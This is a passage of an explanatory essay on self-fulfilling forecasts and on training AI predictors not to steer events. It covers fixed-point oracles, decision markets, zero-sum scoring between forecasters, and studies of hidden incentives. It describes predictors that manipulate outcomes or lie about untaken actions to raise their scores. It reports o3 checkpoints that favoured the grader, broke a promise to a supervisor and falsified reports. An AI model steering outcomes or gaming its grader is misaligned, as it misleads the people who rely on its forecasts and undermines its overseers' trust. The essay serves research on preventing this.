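A hospital or a lender could run an audit on this scale because it makes thousands of similar forecasts about separate people. Each election, war or financial crisis happens only once, and the forecast for it is either public or sealed. A forecaster would need hundreds of similar events to estimate the difference between the two. By the time 770 national elections had taken place, the forecaster's influence would probably have changed.

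Withholding a forecast from some people does not solve this. If a newspaper shows its recession forecast to half of its readers, both halves still live through the same recession or recovery. The newspaper could compare how much each half saves or spends, but it would need an economic model to estimate the chance of a recession from those differences. Readers also talk to each other, so the other half would soon hear the forecast.

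Even separate events can affect one another. If a published forecast causes a run on one bank, depositors may panic at another bank whose forecast was sealed. Runs then become more common in both groups, so the difference between the two groups understates the forecaster's influence.

### A range fixed by a rule

A counterfactual answer describes what would happen if nobody read it, so it may not hold once someone does. Suppose a founder asks an oracle for the chance that a new company will succeed. Without a forecast the chance is 40%, so a counterfactual oracle gives 40%. The founder finds this discouraging, and the chance falls to 31%. The answer was correct for the situation before the founder read it. It can still be useful as a warning, but it is no longer the company's chance of success.

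A self-consistent forecast would account for the founder's reaction, but in this example 10%, 80% and 90% are all self-consistent. The oracle would have to pick one, and could learn to use that choice to steer the outcome.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor under development at the research organisation LawZero that faces this difficulty. During training, its developers would trace out the response function by asking the predictor, for different values of q, what the chance of an event would be if its answer were q. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to ensure that the replies are accurate. Where several forecasts would be self-consistent, it suggests choosing between them without regard to the consequences, for example by picking the one that commits the least about the future. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*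 (2026) treats published predictions as interventions in the world, and in its account this choice arises only when someone deploys the predictor.

Another 2026 proposal removes the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities, found by a rule that its designers fix in advance. In the version that reports a range, the calculation for the founder's company goes as follows:

1. Start with no answer. The chance of success is then 40%, so the range begins as 40% alone.
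2. Work out what would happen if the oracle published 40%. The chance would be 31%, so extend the range down to 31%.
3. Work out what would follow from publishing any part of the new range. The lowest result is 23%, so extend the range to 23%.
4. Continue until the range stops growing. The lower end falls to 17% and 14%, and eventually settles at 10%.

The oracle reports "between 10% and 40%". The range is self-consistent because publishing it, or any part of it, leads to a chance of success that is still inside it. This assumes that a range never causes a reaction that none of its individual values would cause.

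Let F(C) be the set of all chances that could result from publishing any part of a set C, or from publishing nothing. A larger set has more parts, so F(C) never loses members when C grows. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore guarantees that F has a least fixed point, the smallest set for which F(C) = C. There is only one such set, so the oracle has no choice about which set to give.

The rule works even when no single forecast can come true. For the hospital's patients, the set containing 20% and 90% is self-consistent, because the unit's response to any part of it leads to one of those two death rates. The doctors would learn both possible risks, but not which one results from extra care. If an answer has no influence on the outcome, the rule gives a single probability.

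The designers still have to choose a rule, and the range depends on their choice. The range of 10% to 40% leaves out 80% and 90% because the calculation starts at 40% and moves down, although either forecast would come true if the oracle announced it. A different rule, which starts with every self-consistent forecast as well as the 40%, gives a range of 10% to 90%. That rule treats all the possibilities alike but gives the founder much less information.

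The answer can also be awkward to report. If wide ranges unsettle the founder and pull the company's chances back towards 40%, and the oracle can report any set rather than just a range, the smallest self-consistent set contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus isolated points above that. The oracle also has to predict how people would react to many answers it never gives, and an outcome can test only its prediction for the answer it gives.

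### Keeping score of a range

The Brier score compares one probability with one outcome, so it cannot directly score a range such as "between 10% and 40%". If a scorekeeper uses whichever probability in the range turns out best, a forecaster can get a perfect score every time by answering "between 0% and 100%". If the scorekeeper uses the worst, a narrower range never scores worse than a wider range containing it, which encourages the forecaster to claim more certainty than they have. If only the midpoint counts, a range of 10% to 40% scores the same as 0% to 50%. The scorekeeper could add a penalty for width, but would have to decide how large it should be for each percentage point.

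A scorekeeper can at least check whether ranges are compatible with what happened. Of 100 companies given a range of 10% to 40%, 10 to 40 should succeed, allowing for chance. But wide ranges pass this test easily, so passing it is weak evidence of skill.

The 2026 proposal avoids the problem by scoring a different part of the system, a neural network inside the oracle. For any given range, the network predicts a single probability for the outcome if that range is published. It might predict, for instance, a 20% chance of success if the founder sees "between 10% and 40%". Developers can score these predictions in the ordinary way, and a separate search uses them to find the range to report.

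An oracle could build an accuracy record from these internal predictions, as long as nobody who could affect the outcome saw them beforehand. The record would measure how well the oracle predicts events that its published ranges have influenced, rather than how well it could have predicted them if it had published nothing.

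## Forecasts conditional on a decision, and competition between forecasters

A forecaster can avoid predicting readers' reactions by making the reaction part of the question. A conditional forecast gives a separate probability of an event for each action the reader could take. For the intensive care patients, that means a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it.

A conditional forecast can be right even where no single-number forecast can, as with the health ministry that prevents an outbreak whenever the forecast is 50% or higher. In a similar example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast for a large Covid-19 outbreak of "100% without social distancing, 0% with it" is correct whatever the government does. They call the target of such a forecast "forecast-invariant", meaning that the forecast has no further effect on the outcome once the action is known.

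This condition can fail. If nurses who read a forecast of 90% give up on a patient, the forecast affects the patient's chances even when the official treatment stays the same. The method also works better for a hospital or a government than for a crowd such as a bank's depositors, because a forecaster cannot list every combination of thousands of separate decisions.

The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. Hudson imagines a diner who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish. A forecast that the diner will not enjoy the meal can lead them to order a cheap dish, which may make the forecast come true.

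### Lying about the action that nobody takes

Othman and Sandholm showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that conditional forecasts give forecasters a new way to steer outcomes. Suppose a film studio can afford to make either a comedy, which has a 50% chance of making a profit, or a western, which has a 25% chance. The studio makes whichever film the forecaster says is more likely to make a profit. The forecaster knows both chances and gets a logarithmic score, where closer to zero is better.

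| Forecast for the comedy | Forecast for the western | Film made | Actual chance of profit | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | Comedy | 50% | −0.693 |
| 20% | 25% | Western | 25% | −0.562 |

Suppose a studio uses a forecaster's predictions to choose between making a comedy and a western, and the western's result is easier to predict. The forecaster gets a better score by understating the comedy's chances, because the studio then makes the western. Since the studio never makes the comedy, nobody discovers that the forecaster lied about it.

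Over many such choices, the forecaster would give each film that was made a 25% chance of profit, and about a quarter of them would earn one, so the forecasts that anyone could check would be calibrated. Their expected Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.19, compared with 0.25 for an honest forecaster whose advice led to better films.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can solve this problem when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so correctly forecasting a loss scores as much as correctly forecasting a profit with the same confidence. With two outcomes, an honest forecaster's expected score under any strictly proper symmetric rule is lowest at a probability of 50% and rises toward either extreme. The forecaster therefore prefers the western to the comedy, and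 a 90% risk of death to a 20% risk.

With only two outcomes, an asymmetric scoring rule can solve the problem. If the studio uses the Brier score, where lower is better, and subtracts one point for every profitable film, an honest forecaster expects to score −0.25 for the comedy and −0.0625 for the western. The forecaster now wants the studio to make the comedy, and still does best by forecasting its chances accurately.

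Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020 that the expert should choose the action and receive a reward proportional to how good the result is. Most decisions have many possible outcomes, and the decision-maker would have to put a value on each. Hudson objects in *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* that anyone who could state all those values in advance would already have solved much of the problem of aligning AI. If the decision-maker instead judges the result afterwards, an AI could raise its reward through bribery or threats.

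### Taking every action some of the time

The economist Robin Hanson proposed "decision markets", in which a decision-maker opens a betting market for each possible action, uses the prices to choose one, and cancels all bets on the others. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) showed how an expert could exploit such a market and how to prevent this.

In their example, a manager will hire one of two software developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance, while an expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. The markets pay for improving a forecast, so an honest expert earns nothing if the manager hires B. The expert can instead raise A's price to 70% and bet against B until B's price falls below that, so that the manager hires A and the expert profits from correcting A's price.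 The bets against B cost nothing because the market cancels them when B isn't hired. Here the expert steers towards the less predictable result because the profit comes from knowing more than the market.

The solution of Chen and colleagues has two parts. The decision-maker chooses at random, giving every action some chance, and divides the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. If the studio makes the film with the better forecast 95% of the time, it multiplies the score for the other film by 20. The expected score is then

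0.95 × (score for the favourite)/0.95 + 0.05 × (score for the other film)/0.05,

which is simply the sum of the two scores. The forecaster can no longer gain by changing which film the studio prefers. Honest forecasts for both films have an expected total of −1.255, and understating the comedy at 20% lowers it to −1.479.

Chen and colleagues proved that a scoring rule can make honesty the unique best strategy in a decision market only if every action has a positive probability of being chosen. They also showed that the possible payments grow without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero, so a decision-maker with a fixed budget can work out how much randomness is necessary. Suppose there are ten actions, each of which could cost the market at most $1 before the scores are divided by the chosen action's probability. With a budget of $50, each action needs at least a 2% chance, so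 the favourite can have at most 82%. A budget of $1,000 would raise that maximum to 99.1%.

The manager in the example would sometimes have to hire the developer who seems worse, which Chen and colleagues admit is "simply not credible behavior". A hospital would have to refuse care to some patients who need it. If forecasters expect the decision-maker to ignore an unwelcome random draw, they again have an incentive to lie. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices, and that an AI would need an enormous amount of training data to learn from very rare actions. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) still describes using markets to make real decisions as a hard problem.

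### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's joint scoring rule removes the need for random choices by using at least two forecasters. For the action taken, each forecaster receives

own score − average score of the other forecasters,

where the scores come from an ordinary symmetric, strictly proper rule such as the logarithmic score. These relative scores always add up to zero. If both of the studio's forecasters know the true chances, making the western instead of the comedy raises both of their ordinary scores by the same amount, and the gain cancels out. Making the world less predictable doesn't help them either.

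In the main version of the theorem, the decision-maker is "optimistic", which means using the most favourable forecast that anyone gives for each action. Hudson proves that the decision-maker then takes the best action in every equilibrium, and that every forecaster is honest about that action. An equilibrium is a set of forecasts from which no forecaster can gain by changing only their own. For two forecasters advising the studio, the proof works as follows:

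1. A forecaster who is honest about both films can't expect a score below zero, because no report about the film made can beat an honest one. The scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium both forecasters expect exactly zero.
2. Suppose that both claim the western has a 60% chance of profit, and the studio makes it. Either of them could switch to the honest 25% without changing the decision, since the studio would still use the other's 60%. The switch would gain about 0.25 points, so this is not an equilibrium.
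3. Suppose that both give the comedy 20%, and the studio makes the western. Either could switch to the honest 50%, which would make the studio choose the comedy and gain about 0.22 points. This is not an equilibrium either.

If only one of the forecasters misstates the chances of the film that the studio makes, that forecaster expects a score below zero and would score higher by being honest.

When two forecasters disagree, a decision-maker may be unwilling to ignore the less favourable forecast. Hudson shows that following one of the two forecasters at random also works. Averaging the two forecasts works too, if the decision-maker's preferences meet a standard condition for consistency. With three or more forecasters, averaging can fail because one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others. An earlier version of Hudson's paper proves that averaging does work if groups of forecasters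 can coordinate, since all the others can then act together against a liar.

The rule does not reward honest forecasts for actions that nobody takes, but it limits how dishonest they can be. If one forecaster gave the western less than about 8%, the other could claim slightly over 50%, get the studio to make it, and win on the logarithmic score. Forecasts for the western can therefore be anywhere between about 8% and 50% in equilibrium. With the Brier score, even 0% would be possible.

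A decision-maker who needs accurate forecasts for several actions can choose randomly among them. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this doesn't require any chance of taking a terrible action. Hudson also considers always taking an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. In theory this makes the forecasters honest about everything, but the slightest error in a forecast could lead to a very bad choice.

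The method can handle a long list of actions. The decision-maker splits the list in half, asks how things would turn out if the final choice came from one half or the other, and repeats the process with the half that has the better forecast. Ten such comparisons are enough for 1,024 actions, so the diner could use the method to choose among all the dishes on all the menus.

Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule must be zero-sum if it produces honest forecasts and the best decision, whatever the decision-maker prefers. Hudson concludes that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

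The essay extends the idea to forecasts that are not conditional on an action. If one forecaster publishes a forecast and the others' forecasts stay hidden until the outcome is known, they all give the same self-consistent forecast in equilibrium, if one exists. In the bank-run example, they would gain nothing by choosing 90% over 10%, but they would also have no incentive to choose 10%, the safer forecast. The method also requires naming the public forecaster in advance. If a random draw decides whose forecast to publish, a self-consistent forecast may no longer be an equilibrium.

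### Tests in a toy environment

Hudson tested the rule on small AI models in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true chance of each outcome. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually took the actions whose forecasts it preferred. During training, the models could improve their scores by learning the true chances or by influencing the decision.

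The first experiment compared ordinary scoring with two versions of zero-sum scoring. In one, each model competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the model produced two slightly different forecasts, which competed against each other.

With ordinary scoring, the models became the most accurate about the actions taken. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. The problem was self-reinforcing, because a model could avoid the penalty for a bad forecast by making sure that nobody took the action it concerned. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy improved on both measures and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Anyone who checked only the forecasts for actions taken would have ranked the manipulative models first.

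The second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer the decision. Hudson compared both zero-sum methods with simply removing the reward for influencing the decision, which resembles training on historical data. Competition between identical copies worked about as well as removing the reward. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced steering faster and further, and left the decision-maker better off. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the reward, but not over identical copies. Hudson suggests that small differences help because the more accurate forecaster gains if the decision-maker takes the action on which the forecasters disagree.

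The results did not change much when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, or added more competitors. The experiments support the theory in a setting where the designer deliberately created an incentive to steer. They do not show how more capable models would behave, which is why Hudson's essay treats the theorems as the more important result.

### When forecasters know different things

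The main theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true chances. Suppose the studio averages the forecasts of an expert and a rival who knows nothing and always says 50%. If the expert is honest, the averages are 50% for the comedy and 37.5% for the western, so the studio makes the comedy and the expert scores zero. If the expert gives the comedy 20%, its average falls to 35% and the studio makes the western. The expert's expected score rises to 0.131, the same amount a forecaster with no rival would gain from this lie. The rival's score is the same whichever film the studio makes, so it doesn't offset the expert's gain from steering the choice.

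Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work when forecasters have private information, and now doubts that one exists. The choice of an action reveals something about the other forecasts, so each forecaster does best to report the chance of success given that the action is chosen. Hudson conjectures that forecasters who repeatedly publish their predictions would come to agree on the best use of all their information. But they might mislead each other in early rounds to profit from the others' mistakes later.

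Research on persuasion also suggests that competition has limits. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) finds that rivals with directly opposed interests typically reveal everything if each can produce a full range of independent evidence. If they can't, competition may leave the audience with less information.

Under zero-sum scoring, two forecasters can't both gain points by colluding, because one gains only what the other loses, but they can still collude for other reasons. If both own shares in the western, they can both give the comedy 20% and still score zero. Either could gain about 0.22 points by breaking the agreement, but the shares may be worth more to them than that.

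Forecasters who can act on the world have another way to cheat. A reader of Hudson's essay imagines a forecaster who bribes the favourite to drop out of an election and then bets on the opponent. This improves the forecaster's score relative to everyone else's, so zero-sum scoring rewards it. Hudson agrees, and relies on the predictive models being able to act only by making predictions.

### Copies of the same model

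Two copies of one AI model seem to meet the requirement for shared knowledge, but Hudson points out that their incentive to be honest then depends on how each copy reasons about the other. A copy that treats the other's forecast as fixed has a reason to be honest. If it instead expects the other copy to match any forecast it makes, it expects to score zero whatever it predicts, so it gains nothing by being honest.

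Copies may also make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) set up betting markets among AI agents that all used the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each agent started with $100 and traded for three rounds on each of 50 questions with two possible answers. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones.

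They estimated how many independent forecasters such a group is worth with the formula

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. For ten agents the answer is about 1.4. Adding more agents barely helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, so even 1,000 agents would be worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The figure for 1,000 is an extrapolation, but markets with 5 to 40 agents showed the same pattern. Ten agents trading together chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, while one agent working alone managed 70.2%.

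Much of the similarity seems to come from training models to give answers people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Between different model families the correlation was only 0.40, but even at that level, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

Begin and colleagues used small models and factual questions about common misconceptions, which may have made shared errors more likely. The agents did not forecast future events, so the figure of 1.4 may not apply to forecasting. The study's result still points to a difficulty for Hudson's method, which works best when forecasters have the same beliefs. If two copies wrongly believe that the western has a 70% chance of profit, the studio will make it and both will score zero. The copies have no reason to lie, but they cannot correct each other. A forecaster that used a different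 model might notice the mistake, but its different beliefs could bring back the incentive to steer.

### What a relative score leaves out

In equilibrium, every forecaster under Hudson's rule has an expected score of zero, so the scores don't measure accuracy. Two excellent forecasters with average Brier scores of 0.05 would each get a relative score of zero, as would two poor ones with 0.30. A forecaster with an average of 0.20 would score well against a rival with 0.30 but badly against one with 0.10. A public record of relative scores therefore ranks forecasters only within one group, and it can change when someone joins or leaves.

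The decision-maker could also publish the ordinary scores, but these would cover only the actions taken and would look better when those actions had predictable results. Publishing them would restore the incentive to steer the decision if forecasters cared more about their public reputation than about their relative scores. A separate test on sealed forecasts would avoid this problem.

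## Whether trained AI predictors learn to steer outcomes

Even if a scoring rule rewards steering, a model trained with it may never learn to steer. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, compare this with how developers test AI models. A model would do better on a test if it memorised the answers, but it can't learn to because developers keep the test questions out of its training data. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when the model doesn't learn to pursue it, and warn that an apparently harmless change in the training method can reveal it. Researchers disagree about whether the incentive to steer would stay hidden from an AI that makes public forecasts.

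### Training on events that are already over

The simplest way to hide the incentive is to train on past events. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small language models on old questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus. The questions all came from after the models' original training data ended, so the models could not have read the answers. They could look up background on Wikipedia, but only in article versions from before the simulated forecast date. No forecast could change an event that was already over, so the steering term was zero for every question and a model could improve its accuracy only by predicting better.

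Levy got better results by training on questions that were still open. The training used the 512 most-traded yes-or-no questions on the betting site Polymarket and rewarded the model for matching the current market price. A price is a less noisy target than a single outcome. The right forecast for rolling a six is about 17%, but under a reward based on outcomes, a model that said 100% scores higher than one that said 17% whenever a six comes up. After training on prices, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the market's probabilities more closely than Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model.

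Here too, the model could not influence its reward, provided that no trader saw its forecasts before Levy recorded the prices. Publishing the forecasts and then training on later prices would make that influence possible. Prices can move within minutes of a forecast, while the event may be months away, so a widely read model could move the price much more easily than it could change the event.

Even then, the incentive to steer would depend on the details of training. Levy's method, group relative policy optimisation, generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a developer published one of the answers and scored all of them on the same outcome. If the published answer made the event more predictable, and the other answers were close to it, their scores would rise almost as much. Most of the gain from steering would then cancel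 out in the comparison with the average, as it does under Hudson's relative scores.

Some people argue that a predictor would steer outcomes only if somebody designed it to. This argument came up in a 2012 debate about "tool AI", software that gives people information and leaves all actions to them. On this view, a system that steers has to work out how accurate each possible answer would be once people had read it, and then choose the most accurate one. That takes a complete predictor plus extra machinery for choosing among its answers, which an engineer who only wanted predictions could leave out.

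Rubi and Johannes apply similar reasoning to what a model would learn. An honest model and a model that chooses its answers to maximise its score must both estimate probabilities, but the second must also calculate which answer would score best. Under a proper scoring rule, that calculation never changes the answer to a question about the past, so training doesn't reward it. A model may therefore learn the simpler, honest policy.

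The opposing view in 2012 was that a predictor's own output is an ordinary part of the world, so a system that is good at predicting people would, by default, also predict how they react to its forecasts. An honest public forecaster needs to predict those reactions too. The system is steering only if it uses these predictions to find the answer with the best score rather than to work out the true probability.

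### Three models with the same training record

When a model is trained only on past events, its answers cannot affect the outcomes it predicts. Rubi and Johannes point out that very different policies would therefore do equally well in training.

In the concert example, half of the concerts sell out when nobody publishes a forecast. Suppose three models learn from records of such concerts. All three give each concert a 50% chance of selling out, for an expected Brier score of 0.25. The newspaper then starts to publish their forecasts, and each model has enough information to work out how readers will respond.

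| What the model does with a public question | Published forecast | Chance of a sell-out | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer | 50% | 56% | 0.250 |
| Reports the chance it expects after publication | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| Chooses the answer with the best expected score | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |

Only the third model steers, but a developer could not have picked it out from its training record.

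Models could also differ in how far ahead they optimise. A model that maximised its total accuracy over all questions might give answers that bring it many easy questions. One that minimised its total error might discourage people from asking it anything. Another might use later answers to make its earlier forecasts come true. Rubi and Johannes think ordinary training may well produce models that optimise only for the current question, but nobody can guarantee this or check it with current methods. They would prefer a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores every effect of its answers, but they think one is unlikely to arise by default and do not know how to train one.

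They are somewhat less worried about a model that considers only how its answer affects the current question. Such a model can influence events only through people who react to its forecasts, and people usually won't act on a forecast if they can see that doing so will hurt them. Rubi and Johannes give the exception of investors who sell because an oracle has predicted a fall. Depositors in a bank run are in the same position, because each gains by withdrawing early even though the run harms them as a group.

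Careful developers can keep anyone from reading a training forecast before its outcome is known. Critics reply that a very capable model could infer that self-fulfilling forecasts are possible without ever having seen one, just as Grunberg and Modigliani proved without data that a public forecast can come true. But that inference would not lead the model to make self-fulfilling forecasts unless training had also produced a general tendency to pursue high scores. Without evidence of such a tendency, some find the worry far-fetched compared with the risks from AI agents.

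### Searching for a consistent story

A predictor might also arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without pursuing a high score. Online discussions of the "Predict-O-Matic", an imaginary machine that can predict anything, describe how. Suppose the machine drafts a story about the future and revises whatever seems implausible, and it has learned that its published forecasts usually come true. It would then probably revise any story in which its forecast fails.

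Suppose someone asks the machine about the bank. In the first draft of its story, the machine publishes a 70% chance of a run. Publishing that forecast would make a run slightly more likely than 70%, so the machine raises the forecast in the story and keeps revising until the forecast matches the chance of a run, at 90%. The newspaper followed the same steps when it revised its forecasts, but the machine takes them all before giving its first answer.

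If the machine has learned that some other forecaster is usually right, and that forecaster's opinion affects the bank, the same revisions lead to a self-fulfilling forecast by that forecaster, even if the machine does not model itself. This result is not certain, because fixing one part of the story can make another less plausible. But a story in which the forecast comes true is among the most plausible available, so a thorough search would tend to find one.

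Unlike an oracle that compares scores, this machine does not favor predictable outcomes, and its answer depends on its first draft. One suggested remedy is to ask it what would happen if people ignored every forecast, including those of other predictors.

### Keeping whichever model does best

Developers can also end up choosing a model that steers outcomes, even if its training didn't reward steering, when they try several models in public and keep the one with the best record. In the bank-run example, announcing a 100% chance of a run gives the best expected score. Suppose a developer tries models that announce different chances, gives each its own group of similar banks, and keeps the most accurate. If one of them always announces 100%, the developer will probably keep it, although it causes the most runs.

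Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of selection with population-based training, which trains many models side by side. At regular intervals, the method replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as how fast each model learns.

In their first test, a model predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number but removes all the error on the second.

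In the second test, a model played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the model's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A model that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current round, so the model should have learned to defect.

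Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Population-based training often failed them, especially with large populations and frequent replacement. Both methods used the same measure of success, so the added layer of selection revealed the incentive.

Another learning method, Q-learning, sometimes failed the second test even without selection between models, learning to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. It tended to repeat its last move, so when it cooperated, it had usually just cooperated on the previous move as well. Rewards were higher at those times, which raised its estimate of the value of cooperating. These failures depended on a starting point the researchers had chosen. Without it, Q-learning always learned to defect.

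Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A model predicted which article each user would click on. Showing users a topic at the top of the page increased their type's interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Models became accurate sooner with population-based training than with ordinary training, but the mix of users also changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the service. The extra change appeared only among models with more than 60% accuracy. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

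The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which repeatedly moves each model to a different copy of the environment so that it cannot benefit from changes it made earlier. This removed most of the steering in the first two tests, although models in small populations with frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work in the news simulation.

Krueger and colleagues used tiny models and built the feedback into each environment, as Hudson later did in the experiments on conditional forecasts, so their failure rates don't indicate how often steering happens in practice. But Krueger and colleagues did find that a developer can cause steering by changing how the models compete, even if the accuracy measure stays the same.

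### A training run that increasingly favoured the grader

Whether a language model would steer outcomes may depend on whether training has taught it to do the task or to get a good grade. The two often lead to the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers studied four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

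The method has four steps:

1. Write thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe a grader with one preference and users with the opposite one. The grader might favour single quotation marks in computer code, for example, and users double ones.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
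4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often each uses single quotation marks.

A model whose style follows the grader's preference in both cases is favouring the grader over the users. Højmark and colleagues did not simply state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They gave the users the opposite preference because a model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

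The researchers first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified which of the three a model had been trained to please, although on three of the four sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 favoured the grader more strongly than earlier ones did, whether the alternative was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The models' preferences among the other authorities changed much less.

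In a further experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. One copy of the model learned from documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned from documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

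| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was also much more sensitive to the grader's preference in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports.

A forecasting model is graded by its accuracy score. A model that has learned to pursue the score itself would have a reason to choose the 80% concert forecast over the honest 60%. However, the experiments covered coding and honesty, and none of the models could affect the events on which a forecast would be scored. To influence a concert's outcome, a model would also have to recognise that people will read its forecast, and to estimate how they will respond.

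Researchers could use the same method to test for steering, by training one copy of a forecasting model on documents in which the public reads its forecasts and another on documents in which the forecasts stay sealed. Of the three concert models, the first would forecast 50% in both cases, the second would forecast 50% when sealed and 60% when public, and the third would forecast 50% when sealed and 80% when public. A change in the forecast would not prove steering, since the honest forecast changes as well. The researchers would also have to know the response function, which they could arrange by simulating the readers.

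### LawZero's training rule

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a training method designed to keep a predictor from developing goals of its own. LawZero's predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Its training error is zero only if its answers match the probabilities obtained by applying Bayes' rule to those records and some broad starting assumptions.

The central requirement is that training be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no part of it may reward, penalise or rank a predictor for what happens when people see its answers. This applies to choosing between saved versions of a model as well as updating each one, so developers may not keep whichever version's published predictions proved most accurate. They may, however, add the events that followed publication to the records for a later training run.

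The predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, such as how likely a bank run would be if it published a forecast of 90%. Training rewards it for answering correctly, not for making the run more or less likely.

A mathematical version of the requirement uses symmetry. Roughly, swapping two possible futures that look equally likely beforehand should make no difference. The paper illustrates this with a point that moves left or right along a line. The point moves right with the probability the predictor publishes, within limits of 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. A predictor could steer the point to +5 by forecasting a rightward move whenever it is below +5 and a leftward move whenever it is above. A predictor that respects left-right symmetry cannot do this, because any pull towards +5 must come with an equal pull towards −5. It could still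 hold the point at 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in the same place.

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

A predictor counts as dangerous if publishing its answers would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, even with a guardrail that uses the predictor's own estimates to withhold harmful answers. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R times C. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

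The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that must misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not rely on this calculation, and real errors may be far from independent. A single mistaken belief, such as that regular users are never at risk, could cause all 10,000 misjudgements.

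The theorem also assumes a limit on C instead of proving one. Consequence-invariance removes the most obvious reason for training to favour dangerous predictors, but training could still favour them by accident. Nobody can calculate C or R directly for a real system. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not confirm it.

An accurate forecast can still cause harm. If a 90% forecast of a bank run starts the run, the forecast is accurate, so a perfectly trained predictor could produce it. LawZero leaves this problem to the software around the predictor, which must choose among self-consistent forecasts by explicit rules that people can audit. For example, the software could choose the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The guardrail could also block the 90% forecast if its designers had listed bank runs as a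 harm and a run was unlikely without the forecast.

The hospital with a 70% threshold is a harder case. When no forecast is self-consistent, the paper suggests publishing the one that comes closest. For the hospital's patients, that forecast is 70%, and the unit withholds extra care at that level. The guardrail would allow this forecast because it compares publishing it with publishing nothing, and 90% of these patients would die in either case. The paper assumes that publishing nothing is the cautious choice, which is not true in this hospital.

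The safety argument also leaves out honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, and interactions between several predictors.

LawZero's ban on selecting models by their public record applies only to the developer. Newspapers, investors and the public choose forecasters largely by their records, and a company may withdraw a predictor that loses customers to a more accurate rival. Like population-based training, this competition could favour predictors whose forecasts happened to make events more predictable.

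## Experiments on people who are shown forecasts

A forecast can affect an event only if it changes what people do, not just what they believe or say they will do. People shown an election forecast may become surer who will win, or even say they will stay at home, and still vote as they always have. Experiments have measured effects on beliefs, stated intentions and actions.

### What readers believe

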